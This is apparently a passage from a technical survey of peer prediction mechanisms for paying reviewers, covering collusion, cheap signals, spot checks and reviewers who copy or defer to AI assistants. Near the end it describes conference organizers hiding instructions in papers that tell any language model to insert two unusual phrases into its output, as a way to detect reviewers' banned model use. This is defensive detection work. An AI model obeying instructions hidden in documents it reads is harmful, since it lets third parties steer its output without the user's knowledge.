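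Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, examines the same question for the determinant mechanism. A reviewer whose peers apply one rule to every item still can't do better than honesty, even by planning all her verdicts together, so honesty by everyone remains an equilibrium, but the stronger guarantees fail. In Frongillo's example, two reviewers always see the same thing, and two verdicts are equally likely. Honest reports on four items earn them a quarter of a point on average, but they earn a full point every time if they both alternate between the two verdicts without looking at the items. In the running example, honest reviewers average 0.0064 points, so alternating would earn about 156 times as much.

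Shuffling protects against this pattern because the reviewers' alternating verdicts no longer fall on the same arguments. The reviewers could still coordinate on something visible in the arguments, such as the first letter of the title.

### Impressions finer than a verdict

A reviewer usually knows more than whether she has found a flaw. A reviewer who has found a subtle equivocation expects only 10% of her peers to call that argument flawed, compared with 35% for arguments in general. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, she expects −0.25 points for reporting the equivocation and +0.25 for hiding it. The theorem doesn't apply to her case because it allows only two signals, so finding a subtle equivocation counts as the same signal as finding an ordinary flaw.

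The same gap between impressions and verdicts makes it hard for a payer to set a standard. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, model reviewers who form an impression on a continuous scale and report "high" if the impression is above a cut-off. In their main example, the impression is the item's true quality plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution.

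Suppose the payer uses output agreement and announces a cut-off of 0.1. A reviewer whose impression is 0.11 should say "high", but she thinks her peer has only a 48% chance of being above the cut-off, so she says "low". As others near the cut-off do the same, the effective cut-off rises to perhaps 0.13, then 0.16, and eventually everyone says "low" about everything. A cut-off of exactly zero would hold, but any small disturbance would start it drifting up or down.

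Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, the cut-off drifts the other way. A borderline reviewer compares her peer's chance of saying "high" about this item with his overall rate of saying it, and in the same example this moves the cut-off back to zero from either side. This is an improvement, because the useless equilibria become unstable. But zero is the only stable cut-off, so reviewers will end up giving each verdict to half of the items, whatever the payer announced. Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for the determinant mechanism and the robust Bayesian truth serum. If a payer wants "flawed" to mean "fatally flawed", reviewers may gradually apply it to smaller faults as well.

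One proposal is to ask reviewers for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, and score it with Correlated Agreement. The payer can then decide which grades count as a pass. By adjusting the scoring, the payer can sustain a wider range of cut-offs, though still not every possible one.

### Bonuses and thresholds

The guarantees so far concern average scores, so they depend on a reviewer's reward rising in proportion to her score. Rewards often don't work that way. An employer may give a bonus to everyone above a threshold, and a student may care only about the letter grade. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore require that, for every possible threshold, honesty give a reviewer at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy, provided her peers are honest. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score.

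None of the earlier mechanisms has this property in general. With the peer truth serum, for instance, a match on "flawed" paid $325 in the running example and a match on "sound" paid $175. Someone who needs $325 will get it 35% of the time by always saying "flawed", but only 16% of the time by reading and reporting honestly. Correlated Agreement fails instead for a reviewer who wants to avoid the lowest possible score. If she judges two arguments and each serves as the comparison for the other, honest reporting gives her that score about 7% of the time, while giving the same verdict on both rules it out.

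The simplest solution is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as Miller and colleagues proposed for people who dislike risk. With only two outcomes, a higher average payoff means a higher chance of winning. But the lottery adds luck, which makes it harder to tell a diligent reviewer from a lazy one. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by dividing the items into groups, holding a separate lottery for each, and averaging the results.

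They also propose *enforced agreement*, which avoids lotteries over the score. The payer decides beforehand how many verdicts of each kind he will count. For 20 arguments he might choose 13 "sound" and 7 "flawed". If a reviewer says "sound" 16 times, he changes three of those, chosen at random, to "flawed", and pays her for each match with her peer. If she says "sound" all 20 times, he changes seven, and she matches an honest peer 54.5% of the time. An honest reviewer matches an honest peer about 61% of the time, even though the payer usually changes one or two of her verdicts.

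With two verdicts, and careful readers who tend to agree, enforced agreement gives honest reviewers the best chance of reaching any threshold. This no longer holds with three or more verdicts. A simulation had 50 workers label 500 items, using error patterns from real data on whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus needed the smallest budget to induce a given level of effort, and its advantage grew as the target effort rose. The simulated workers always chose the effort that suited them best, so the result depends on people responding to incentives as the theory predicts.

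### Ranking arguments

Simple agreement, which gave poor incentives for verdicts, works much better for comparisons. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask reviewers to rank a set of items. A reviewer gains a point for every pair of items that she and a peer put in the same order, and loses one for every pair they put in opposite orders. If the items are five arguments, there are ten pairs, so her score against one peer lies between −10 and +10. Statisticians call this way of comparing rankings *Kendall's tau*.

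Suppose a reviewer has found a flaw in argument A and none in argument B. She still expects her peer to call A "sound" with probability 0.54. But the chance that he finds a flaw in A and none in B is 0.46 × 0.71 = 0.33, while the chance of the reverse is only 0.54 × 0.29 = 0.15. If he tosses a coin whenever he has no preference, he will rank B above A 59% of the time, so she has no reason to hide the flaw. Output agreement favors "sound" because most arguments get that verdict, but neither order of two unfamiliar arguments is more likely beforehand.

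Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that if a reviewer's peers rank honestly, ranking honestly gives her the best chance of reaching any given score. This holds even when she knows much more than a ranking can convey, and reviewers can differ in accuracy. It requires the items to be interchangeable before review and each reviewer to be more likely to see any two items in their true order than in reverse. An argument by a famous philosopher could violate the first condition, because a reviewer who finds a flaw in it may still expect her peers to rank it first.

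Reviewers who all submit the same prearranged ranking would also earn the maximum. The payer can make it harder to coordinate this way by giving each reviewer the items in a different order and under different labels. The scores tracked the quality of reports better than those of the other mechanisms tested, both on simulated rankings and on a dataset of people's sushi preferences.

The top-ranked argument may still be unsound, since reviewers can rank arguments that are all flawed. The payer could add an argument he already knows is barely acceptable and keep only those that reviewers rank above it, provided they can't tell which one he added.

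## Collusion and agreement that carries no information

Under these mechanisms, a reviewer does best by being honest if her peers are honest too. If they aren't, she may earn more by going along with them. This is often called collusion, but reviewers can all stop reading what they review without communicating. Some or all of them can also make an explicit pact, or one person can pose as several reviewers.

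### When everyone says "sound"

Under the original peer prediction method, an honest reviewer in the running example averages −0.63 points. If everyone says "sound" without reading, each reviewer is scored on a forecast that gave a 0.71 probability to another reviewer saying "sound", and so gets ln 0.71, or −0.34. At $830 per point, that pays $242 more per argument than honesty, and each reviewer also avoids $20 worth of reading. No reviewer gains by switching to "flawed" alone, because that would score −0.62.

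This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which reports don't depend on the arguments. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call it the oblivious equilibrium. Another is everyone saying "flawed". That pays less than honesty under this schedule, but under the cheaper prizes, which pay only for matches, it earns each reviewer $395, compared with about $175 for honesty.

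Jurca and Faltings (2014) point out in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that in every scheme with two verdicts and one peer, reviewers can earn more by colluding than by being honest. To make honesty an equilibrium, the payer must pay more for agreeing with a peer than for contradicting him, whichever verdict the peer gives. Honest reviewers sometimes contradict each other, so they earn less on average than reviewers who all give the verdict with the larger prize for agreement.

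More elaborate schemes can make these equilibria pay badly but can't eliminate them. If everyone ignores the arguments, they are playing an ordinary game with fixed payoffs. Every such game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium, though the players may have to choose at random.

Reviewers can gradually stop reading and always say "sound". Suppose 10% of a reviewer's peers have done so. Her gain from reading falls from 0.024 points to 0.012, so the payer would have to offer about $1,700 per point to keep her reading. If he still offers $830, she stops too, which lowers the gain for everyone else. Once about 20% of her peers have stopped, she would do better to say "sound" even if she had read the argument and found a flaw. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* cites a laboratory game in which players coordinated on uninformative answers, and another study in which this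 was not a problem.

### A pact among some of the reviewers

Suppose 100 reviewers read each argument, and the payer compares each reviewer with all the others and averages the scores. Some of the reviewers agree before reading that they will always say "sound". Compared with reporting honestly, a member of this pact loses 0.024 points in each comparison with an outsider and gains 0.292 in each comparison with another member, so the pact raises its members' scores only if it has at least nine members. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, give a general formula for this threshold and prove that no smaller group can gain from any other plan made before reading.

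A cautious reviewer might join a pact only if she expected to gain even after finding a flaw, which would take a pact of 18. But the threshold hardly protects the payer on small panels, because a pact of two is enough when there are 14 reviewers or fewer.

These thresholds don't account for the time it takes to read. At $830 per point, the payment barely covers an honest reviewer's time, so even two colluders out of 100 do better by not reading. If the payer doubles the rate, it takes five colluders for skipping the reading to be more profitable.

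### One reader with several accounts

Suppose one person holds three of the 100 accounts. She reads the argument once and submits her honest verdict from each account. Each account scores as well against outsiders as any honest reviewer, and slightly better overall, because two of its 99 peers always agree with it. She collects three payments and saves $40 worth of reading. The reports are honest, but the payer mistakes one reading for three independent ones. On a panel of ten, she would score even better by reporting "sound" from all three accounts without reading the argument.

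People who share their findings can do the same thing. In deriving their thresholds, Han and colleagues assume that colluders don't do this, and they note that honesty can fail against even a small group that does.

The owner of several accounts also doesn't care which of them earns the money. Suppose the payer announces that he will score account A against account B, and B against an honest stranger. If both accounts always say "sound", B loses $20 on average and A gains $242. Miller and colleagues weren't sure whether the gain would exceed the loss, but here the gain is 12 times as large. Two separate people would need a side payment from A to B, or would have to take turns being A.

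### Swapping the labels

Reviewers could also agree to swap "sound" and "flawed" in their reports, which theorists call a *label permutation*. As with the Bayesian truth serum, a payer who doesn't know the prior can't always pay more for honesty than for such a swap.

To see why, imagine a second batch that mirrors the first. Half the arguments are flawed, and careful readers say "flawed" about 85% of those and about 45% of the sound ones. Honest reports on this batch look exactly like swapped reports on the original, and swapped reports on this batch look exactly like honest reports on the original. A rule based only on reports must pay the same for reports that look the same, so if it pays more for honesty than for swapping on one batch, it pays more for swapping on the other. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*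 therefore exempts label permutations from its strictest guarantees.

A payer who knows the prior can tell which batch he has. The original peer prediction method uses this knowledge, and reviewers who all swapped would average −0.76 points under it instead of −0.63.

Even if the payer doesn't know the prior, reviewers who only want money probably won't attempt a swap, because it takes as much work as honest reporting and pays no more. The payer could also undo a swap completely if he knew the quality of a few of the arguments.

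In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) design payments for people who verify computations on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central authority. A verifier there may be a saboteur who wants valid work rejected. The determinant mechanism would pay her in full for reversing every verdict, even if she were the only one doing so, which is partly why Zhao and colleagues reject it.

### How the defences compare

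| Defence | Some reviewers collude | All collude | Colluders can make side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion-resistant payments | Works against up to half, usually | Works if members follow fixed rules | Needs at least one honest reviewer |
| Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium | No general guarantee | Works if members can't enforce a pact | Fails |
| Subtracting agreement on unrelated items | Stops constant answers, but not prearranged patterns | Same | Same |
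| Zero-sum scoring | Fails | Removes the extra pay, but colluders still save the reading | Same as without them |
| Random, hidden matching | Raises the number of colluders needed | Fails | Stops colluders from choosing who gains, but not a large pact |
| A few honest reviewers | Depends on the payment rule | Prevents a full coalition | One can be enough, at a high price |

### Paying for near-agreement

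Jurca and Faltings observe that even the best product occasionally disappoints someone, so a payer should expect some disagreement among honest reports. With four reviewers, their scheme pays a reviewer for a verdict only when exactly two of her three peers gave the same one. In the running example, the payer could offer $410 for "sound" and $580 for "flawed". An honest reviewer would average about $155, less than the $175 she averages with one peer, because three peers reveal more about the argument. If all four say "sound", each has three matching peers instead of two, so they earn nothing.

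The payer can add a small payment for contradicting peers who all agree, so that a reviewer earns more by disagreeing with them than by joining them. Jurca and Faltings prove that suitable payments exist for any problem with two verdicts and at least four reviewers, and that honesty is then the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed rule. The scheme needs four reviewers so that a reviewer's peers can split in favour of "flawed" or in favour of "sound", as well as agree unanimously on either verdict.

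Colluders can also agree to give different answers. If three say "flawed" and one says "sound", the three collect $580 each and the fourth gets nothing. No payment rule can make honesty the only equilibrium once such plans are possible. The payer can instead offer the token payment for unanimity, so that the fourth reviewer gains by saying "flawed" too and all four end up with almost nothing. But if they keep to the plan and split the money, each gets $435 without reading the argument. They could get the same average by taking turns in the unpaid role over many arguments.

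The scheme does worse when three reviewers collude and one is honest. If the three always say "flawed", each collects $580 whenever the honest reviewer says "sound" and averages $377. None of them can gain by switching. Jurca and Faltings state that having one honest reviewer in four makes honesty the only equilibrium, but this example contradicts their claim.

Their stronger design for partial coalitions makes honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders report. No such payments exist if more than half of the reviewers collude, because the colluders can then offset any set of honest reports. They generated 5,000 random problems with 5 to 25 reviewers and, in more than 95% of them, found payments that could withstand a coalition of half the panel. Protection cost almost nothing against coalitions of less than a third of the panel, but the cost rose exponentially for larger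 ones.

If colluders can make side payments, honesty must maximize their total earnings. In principle, one honest reviewer is enough to achieve this, even if one person holds all the other accounts. The payer can set the payments so that this person's accounts together earn a proper score for forecasting the honest reviewer's verdict. The required payments again rise exponentially once this person holds more than half of the accounts.

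This design assumes that each account has its own observation. Someone with three accounts but only one observation would file two "flawed" verdicts and one "sound" if she found a flaw, and two "sound" verdicts and one "flawed" if she found none, because those combinations imply the forecasts closest to her beliefs. The payer could still tell what she found if he knew the accounts were hers.

The designer must also know the prior and roughly how many people are colluding, since payments designed for one size of coalition may fail against a smaller one. If reviewers can compare notes between reading and reporting, no payment rule can make honesty strictly best. Once a reviewer knows what her peers will say, her payment for each verdict is the same whether or not she found a flaw, so the same verdict pays best in both cases.

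### Leaving a margin for dishonest peers

Zhao and colleagues look for payments that leave a wide margin for error. Suppose honest verification earns at least δ after costs, every other fixed strategy loses at least δ, and no payment or fine exceeds N. In a panel of n verifiers, one dishonest peer can change another verifier's expected payment by at most 2N/(n − 1). Honesty therefore remains the best choice with up to δ(n − 1)/(2N) dishonest peers. If δ is a tenth of N, a panel of 100 can tolerate four dishonest peers.

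The result also covers colluders who maximize their joint earnings, but only if each relies on her own observation. If they pool their observations, they have a reason to file the same report even when they saw different things. Zhao and colleagues leave that problem to future work. They count fake accounts as additional dishonest verifiers, so someone who could open unlimited accounts would overwhelm any such scheme. Blockchains limit this by tying votes to computing power or money, and a payer who hires reviewers can check their identities.

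### Making honesty pay best

Under the Bayesian truth serum, no equilibrium has a higher average information score than honesty. If all reviewers say "sound" and predict that everyone will, they score zero. But a coalition that can enforce a plan isn't limited to equilibria. Suppose the payer sets α, the weight on predictions, to 0.5, and everyone says "sound" while predicting that only 1% will. Each gains ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 points for a surprisingly common answer and loses half as much for a bad prediction. The net score is 2.30, compared with about 0.04 for honesty. Any member could do better by secretly predicting 100%, so the plan would probably collapse among strangers, though it would work for one person who controlled all the accounts.

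Multi-task mechanisms that subtract agreement on unrelated items give a stronger guarantee. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, reviewers who give the same answer on every item earn nothing, however many of them do it. Side payments don't help either, as long as each reviewer's verdict depends only on her own reading.

Colluders can get around this by basing their verdicts on something they can all see. Suppose they say "sound" when the title begins with a letter from A to M, and "flawed" otherwise. They then always match each other on the same argument and, if the rule splits the batch in half, match half the time on unrelated ones. Each earns 0.5 points per argument if everyone joins, compared with 0.08 for honest reading. With 100 reviewers and random matching, colluding earns more than honest reading once 17 have joined, even ignoring the time it saves. Two reviewers who share their readings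 can profit without a rule like this.

### Zero-sum scores and hidden peers

Zero-sum scoring, in which reviewers pay for one another's scores, prevents a coalition of all the reviewers from raising its total score. But scores average zero whether everyone is honest or everyone says "sound", so the reviewers still save $20 each by agreeing on "sound" without reading.

A partial coalition can take money from everyone else. In the earlier example with accounts A and B, A gains $242. Under Miller and colleagues' rules, the payer can't charge a reviewer for a score that her own report affects, so he can't charge B for A's gain. He has to charge a third reviewer, who may be honest.

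They also suggest picking each reviewer's peer at random after all the reports are in. In a panel of 100, A then has only a 1 in 99 chance of drawing B, so the pair's plan no longer raises their scores. Han and colleagues already assume this protection when they derive their thresholds. It is much weaker on a small panel, and it doesn't stop reviewers from following a convention that everyone knows. Jurca and Faltings imagine a public blog where reviewers can read which answer pays best, so they can coordinate without knowing who their peers are.

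According to Lehmann, the picture-labelling ESP Game matched partners at random for each image and banned some words. Banning words makes it harder to use an answer agreed in advance, but a payer asking for judgments can't ban an answer such as "sound". Lehmann also argues that collusion is harder when the payer compares one group's median answer with another's, because a few people can rarely control a median.

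### Invented readings

If all reviewers coordinate and the payer uses only their reports, no payment rule can detect the collusion. If the reviewers can also pay one another, they can find the set of reports that pays the most in total, submit those reports for every argument, and divide the money.

The reviewers don't need side payments to collude. They can set up a program that tosses a coin for each argument and keeps the result secret. If the coin lands heads, the program privately sends each reviewer a separately drawn verdict with an 85% chance of being "sound". If it lands tails, the chance is 45%. These invented verdicts have exactly the same pattern as honest readings of the batch in the running example, so every payment rule pays the same for them on average, even if the payer knows the prior, and each reviewer saves $20. If the rule makes honesty an equilibrium, no reviewer gains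 by changing the verdict she was sent, because it is exactly as informative about her peers' reports as a real reading would be.

Jurca and Faltings avoid this problem by considering only fixed reporting rules, because they say people find random ones hard to understand and use. With such a program, though, reviewers only have to copy the verdicts they receive. To catch the reviewers, the payer needs information from outside their reports, such as an argument he already knows is flawed.

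## Cheap signals, AI assistants and spot checks

Reviewers can agree for the wrong reason without colluding. A tired reviewer might glance at an argument and call it sound because it is long and looks thorough. If other tired reviewers do the same, their verdicts will match, and the payer can't distinguish this from agreement among careful readers. Length is a *cheap signal*, something reviewers can observe with almost no effort. The author's name and the quality of the prose are others.

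Suppose half the arguments are long, and two reviewers report only whether each argument is long. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task scheme, each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per argument, the same as the colluders who went by the first letter of the title. Reviewers who read carefully earn 0.08.

If everyone else reads carefully, a reviewer who judges arguments by their length earns nothing on average, because length doesn't help her predict honest verdicts. Once 14% of her peers judge by length, she earns more by joining them than by reading and reporting honestly, even if reading takes no effort. If reading costs her $20 and the payer offers $500 per point, the threshold falls to 7%. Once 19% judge by length, a reviewer who has read a long argument and found a flaw in it earns more by calling it sound.

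### More than one signal

The truthfulness theorems for multi-task mechanisms assume that a reviewer observes only the signal that the payer wants about each item. Whatever she reports is then a processed version of that signal, and processing can't add information. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this assumption is often false in practice. Students who grade one another's essays can also see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If two students both report an essay's length, their reports have more information in common than if they both report their honest verdicts.

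They also prove that no payment rule can fix this if the payer has only the reports and doesn't know how the signals are distributed. Suppose a cheap signal has the same pattern of agreement as careful verdicts. The payer must then pay the same for both, and reviewers who use the cheap signal avoid the reading. So for any such rule, there are situations in which every reviewer prefers the cheap signal. To find out which signal he is getting, the payer has to compare some of the reports with an outside source.

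### Spot checks

In a *spot check*, someone the payer trusts judges a randomly chosen item, and the payer scores the reviewer against that verdict. He can use Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with the trusted verdict in place of the peer's. In the running example, a careful reader's verdict matches the truth about the checked argument 70% of the time and would match the truth about an unrelated argument 50% of the time, so she earns an average of 0.20 points per check. This equals D/2, where D is the difference between how often readers call sound arguments "sound" and how often they call flawed ones "sound", here 0.40.

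If the payer checks a share q of the arguments and pays a flat fee for the rest, reading adds qD/2 points per argument to her score. Under peer scoring, it adds D²/2. The two are equal when q = D. Here D is 0.4, so peer scoring gives her the same incentive as checks on 40% of the arguments.

As flaws become more persuasive, scoring a reviewer against a peer weakens faster than scoring her against a trusted verdict. A persuasive flaw makes both the reviewer and her peer less reliable, while the trusted verdict stays right.

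| Flawed arguments that fool a careful reader | D | Peer scoring (D²/2) | Checks on 20% of arguments (qD/2) | Share of checks equal to peer scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 40% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5% |

In the last row, the payer would have to offer $16,000 per point under peer scoring to cover $20 worth of reading, or $4,000 per point with checks on a fifth of the arguments.

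This comparison assumes that the trusted verdict is always right. If the trusted person is no better than a peer, each check is worth only D²/2, and checking some of the arguments gives a weaker incentive than peer scoring on all of them. The comparison also assumes that peers read honestly and make independent mistakes. It assumes that a reviewer can only guess if she doesn't read, can't tell which arguments the payer will check, and cares only about her average earnings. It leaves out the cost of the trusted verdicts. The share of sound arguments doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes both incentives by the same factor.

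### Does peer scoring make spot checks worse?

A payer who can check only some of the arguments might replace the flat fee on the rest with peer scoring, hoping to add an incentive at no cost. Gao and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", argue against this for the following reason.

1. With a flat fee, a reviewer earns the same on unchecked arguments whatever she does. She reads if the checks alone make it worthwhile, regardless of what other reviewers do.
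2. With peer scoring and no checks, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports the cheap signal.
3. That equilibrium pays at least as well as honesty, even if reading takes no effort.
4. The payer wants honesty to be the best equilibrium for the reviewers. His checks must therefore either break up the cheap equilibrium or make it less profitable than honesty.
5. To break it up, the checks must persuade one reviewer to read while everyone else reports the cheap signal. They have to cover her effort, as they would with a flat fee, plus whatever she loses by disagreeing with her peers on unchecked arguments.
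6. To make it less profitable, the checks have to cover the effort of reading plus whatever extra the cheap signal earns on unchecked arguments.
7. Either way, the payer needs at least as many checks as he would with a flat fee.

In the running example, at $250 per point, a payer must check 40% of the arguments if he offers a flat fee, but 81% if he uses peer scoring for the rest. At $1,000 per point, the flat fee requires checks on only 10%, while peer scoring still requires 71%. The share he must check under peer scoring stays at or above 68% at any rate of pay, because higher stakes also increase what reviewers earn by agreeing on length.

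Gao and colleagues verified steps 2 and 3 for every mechanism they knew of that works without a known prior and with as few as three reviewers. These include output agreement, the peer truth serum, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme and the robust Bayesian truth serum. They assume that the cheap signal takes no effort to observe, that everyone observes the same value, and that each value is equally common. Reviewers could easily derive such a signal from the text of an item's description.

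The argument depends mainly on step 4. Some payers may accept honesty as one equilibrium among several and trust their reviewers to start there, in which case peer scoring helps. At $200 per point, a payer must check half the arguments if he uses a flat fee, but only 17% if he uses peer scoring on the rest and the peers are honest. Peer scoring makes things worse if reviewers drift towards whichever equilibrium pays them best.

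### Choosing the peers and paying for expertise

Choosing which students to compare can stop that drift. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Teaching staff check only the top layer, and each lower layer's scores depend on agreement with the layer above. Each student is then compared with someone who has a reason to read the work, so honesty is the only equilibrium. The scheme does require students to know which layer they are in.

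Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, propose paying reviewers for what they know beyond the cheap signals. They assume that people who make more effort or have more expertise also know what less careful people would conclude. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. Someone who knows it is Maine probably also knows that most people will say Florida. The payer can therefore ask each reviewer for her own verdict and let her add the verdict that a quicker look would suggest. He then pays mainly for the part of her verdict that the quick look doesn't predict.

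In their worked example, ten people grade essays that vary in quality, writing style and length. In 80% of the essays, style and quality are either both good or both bad. Graders can judge length perfectly, style with 90% accuracy and quality with 70% accuracy. Two graders who look only at length share 0.693 points of information. Looking at style as well raises this to 0.919, and judging quality too raises it only to 0.931. A payer who rewards shared information would therefore pay graders very little extra for judging quality.

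A grader who judges quality has nearly three times as much information about it, beyond what length and style reveal, as one who doesn't. Kong and Schoenebeck set the price of that information at about 424 per point, compared with 0.56 for information about style. At those prices, judging quality is worthwhile for the two graders who can do it with little effort, but not for the other eight, who would need twice as much.

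With a batch of arguments, the payer can apply the idea by comparing long arguments only with other long arguments. Reviewers who go by length will say "sound" about all of them, so they lose as much on the unrelated arguments as they gain on the shared ones. Careful readers still earn 0.08 points. However, the payer must know which signals are cheap, or learn this from a large number of reports. He must also pay enough that at least two reviewers do the most demanding kind of work. If reviewers go by the author's reputation and the payer doesn't know, they will still profit from it.

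### Spot-check equivalents

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, compare mechanisms by how much a payer must spend to get a given level of effort. A mechanism's spot-check equivalent is the share of items the payer would have to check to get the same effort for the same money. An equivalent of 1 means the mechanism motivates people as well as checking every item would, and 0 means it does no better than paying at random. They cite earlier work in which peer prediction rivalled checks on 20% of items when people were already working fairly hard. They conclude that their results refute, or at least qualify, the claim in Gao and colleagues' subtitle.

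They consider payers who rank reviewers by score and award prizes, so they measure how much a reviewer's score responds to her effort relative to how much it varies by chance. In their simplest case, two people compete for one prize, and the prize needed is inversely proportional to the correlation between people's scores and the quality of their work. By this measure, comparing a reviewer with one peer over a long batch in the running example works as well as checking about 15% of the arguments. The figure of 40% was higher because it used only average scores, which don't reflect that a peer's verdict is noisier than the truth.

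Gao and colleagues had course grades in mind, so they minimize the number of checks and treat rewards as free, while Xu and colleagues minimize the money spent. Xu and colleagues also assume that everyone makes the same effort, reports truthfully and makes independent mistakes, so reviewers have no cheap signal to agree on. Peer scoring may well be good value when reviewers are diligent, but that doesn't address the worry that they will stop being diligent.

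### The assistant's verdict

An AI assistant is probably the strongest cheap signal available today. Reviewers who consult the same assistant will get much the same answer to the exact question the payer asked, and unlike length, that answer is often right.

Suppose the assistant is exactly as accurate as one careful reader, makes its mistakes independently of the reviewers, and gives everyone the same answer. A reviewer who copies it while all her peers read earns 0.08 points per argument, as much as she would earn by reading, with no effort. Copying is therefore worthwhile even if no one else does it, unlike going by length, which was worthwhile only if enough others did it too. Careful reading is no longer an equilibrium. If all the reviewers copy, they earn 0.455 points each.

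Spot checks don't solve the problem, because the copier is right as often as the reader. If the assistant has a gap of D_A where a reader has D, reading instead of copying adds only q(D − D_A)/2 under spot checks, and D(D − D_A)/2 under peer scoring with honest peers. Gao and colleagues point out that if a free signal tracked quality perfectly, people wouldn't read however often they were checked, and the payer wouldn't want them to. But the payer needs human reviewers for whatever the assistant misses, and 50 copies of its verdict contain no more information than one, which he could have obtained himself.

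### Scoring only what the assistant doesn't reveal

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Correlated Agreement for workers who may be copying from a language model.

1. The payer asks a model for its own verdict on each item.
2. He groups the items by the model's verdict.
3. A reviewer gains a point if her verdict on an item agrees with a peer's. She loses a point if it also agrees with the peer's verdict on a different item from the same group.

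If the assistant always gives the same verdict on a given argument, a copier says "sound" about every argument in the "sound" group, so she earns nothing on average. Careful readers earn 0.066 points in the running example, which is less than 0.08 because the assistant's verdict already reveals part of what they have in common.

Real models' answers vary from one run to the next. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested five models on 3,459 social media comments that people had labelled for toxicity, and on 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. Among items that one run had answered the same way, other runs of the same model still tended to agree with each other and with the human labellers, so the assumptions behind the paper's strongest guarantee did not hold.

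When the payer used the same model as the cheats, a weaker condition generally held, which was that two people's answers still had more in common than two answers copied from the model, or one of each. This protects against workers who either read an item or don't bother, but not against someone who reads the argument and then combines her verdict with the assistant's, for example by answering "flawed" if either verdict was "flawed".

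To test how well the scores identified cheats, the researchers replaced some workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On the chatbot comparisons, a real worker outscored a simulated cheat 85% of the time under the new method and 70% under ordinary Correlated Agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, those figures fell to 77% and 43% or lower. On the toxicity labels, the new method was only one or two points better. It often beat the ordinary method even when the payer had the model's answers to only half the questions. A payer who doesn't know which model workers are using can calculate the score for each likely model and take the lowest.

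The method assumes that people know something the model doesn't. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if models far surpass people, the method could reward people for the wrong kind of agreement. If an assistant caught every flaw, two readers would have nothing left to agree on except the flaws they both missed. The models in the test, which included GPT-3.5 and three small open models, are far weaker than today's, so this limitation is more serious now than it was in 2025.

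### Reviewers who read and still defer

An AI assistant can affect reviewers' independence even if they don't copy it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Some worked unaided, while others saw a language model's suggested labels as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition.

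The suggestions didn't save time. In the main dataset, unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions were more confident in their answers and failed simple comprehension checks no more often than unaided annotators. But they adopted the suggestions so readily that the distribution of labels changed significantly. The model's measured performance rose when the researchers scored it against the resulting majority labels.

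These annotators were apparently doing the work, so paying them more for effort wouldn't have helped. The payer was no longer getting five independent opinions, although the themes were a matter of interpretation and the model may have improved some of the labels.

This can do a lot of harm even if individual accuracy doesn't change. Suppose every reviewer in the running example reads every argument, but 30% of the time she gives the assistant's verdict instead of her own. If the assistant is as accurate as she is, she is still right 70% of the time. Her score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme rises from 0.08 to 0.11, and her pay rises with it, because she and her peers now share some of the assistant's mistakes. If the reviewers judged independently, a majority of a large panel would catch every flawed argument, since 55% of readers find the flaw. But when the assistant misses a flaw, only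 39% of reviewers report it, so the majority misses it too. This happens with 45% of the flawed arguments.

A payer could forbid assistants, but reviewers may not comply. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied two policies at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with about 24,700 submissions. One policy banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. The survey excluded reviewers the organizers had already caught.

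The organizers caught them by hiding instructions in the papers for any language model to include two unusual phrases in its output. They found the phrases in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. The method has very few false positives, but it works only if the reviewer uploads the paper and submits text that the model wrote. It would miss a reviewer who reads the model's assessment and then types "flawed".

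The researchers randomly chose 10% of the papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved them to the ban. Average scores were almost identical with the ban (3.31) and without it (3.32), as were acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%). In a separate comparison, 940 papers each had some reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and others to the looser policy, and scores under the two policies differed by 0.002 points on average. The looser policy made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer.

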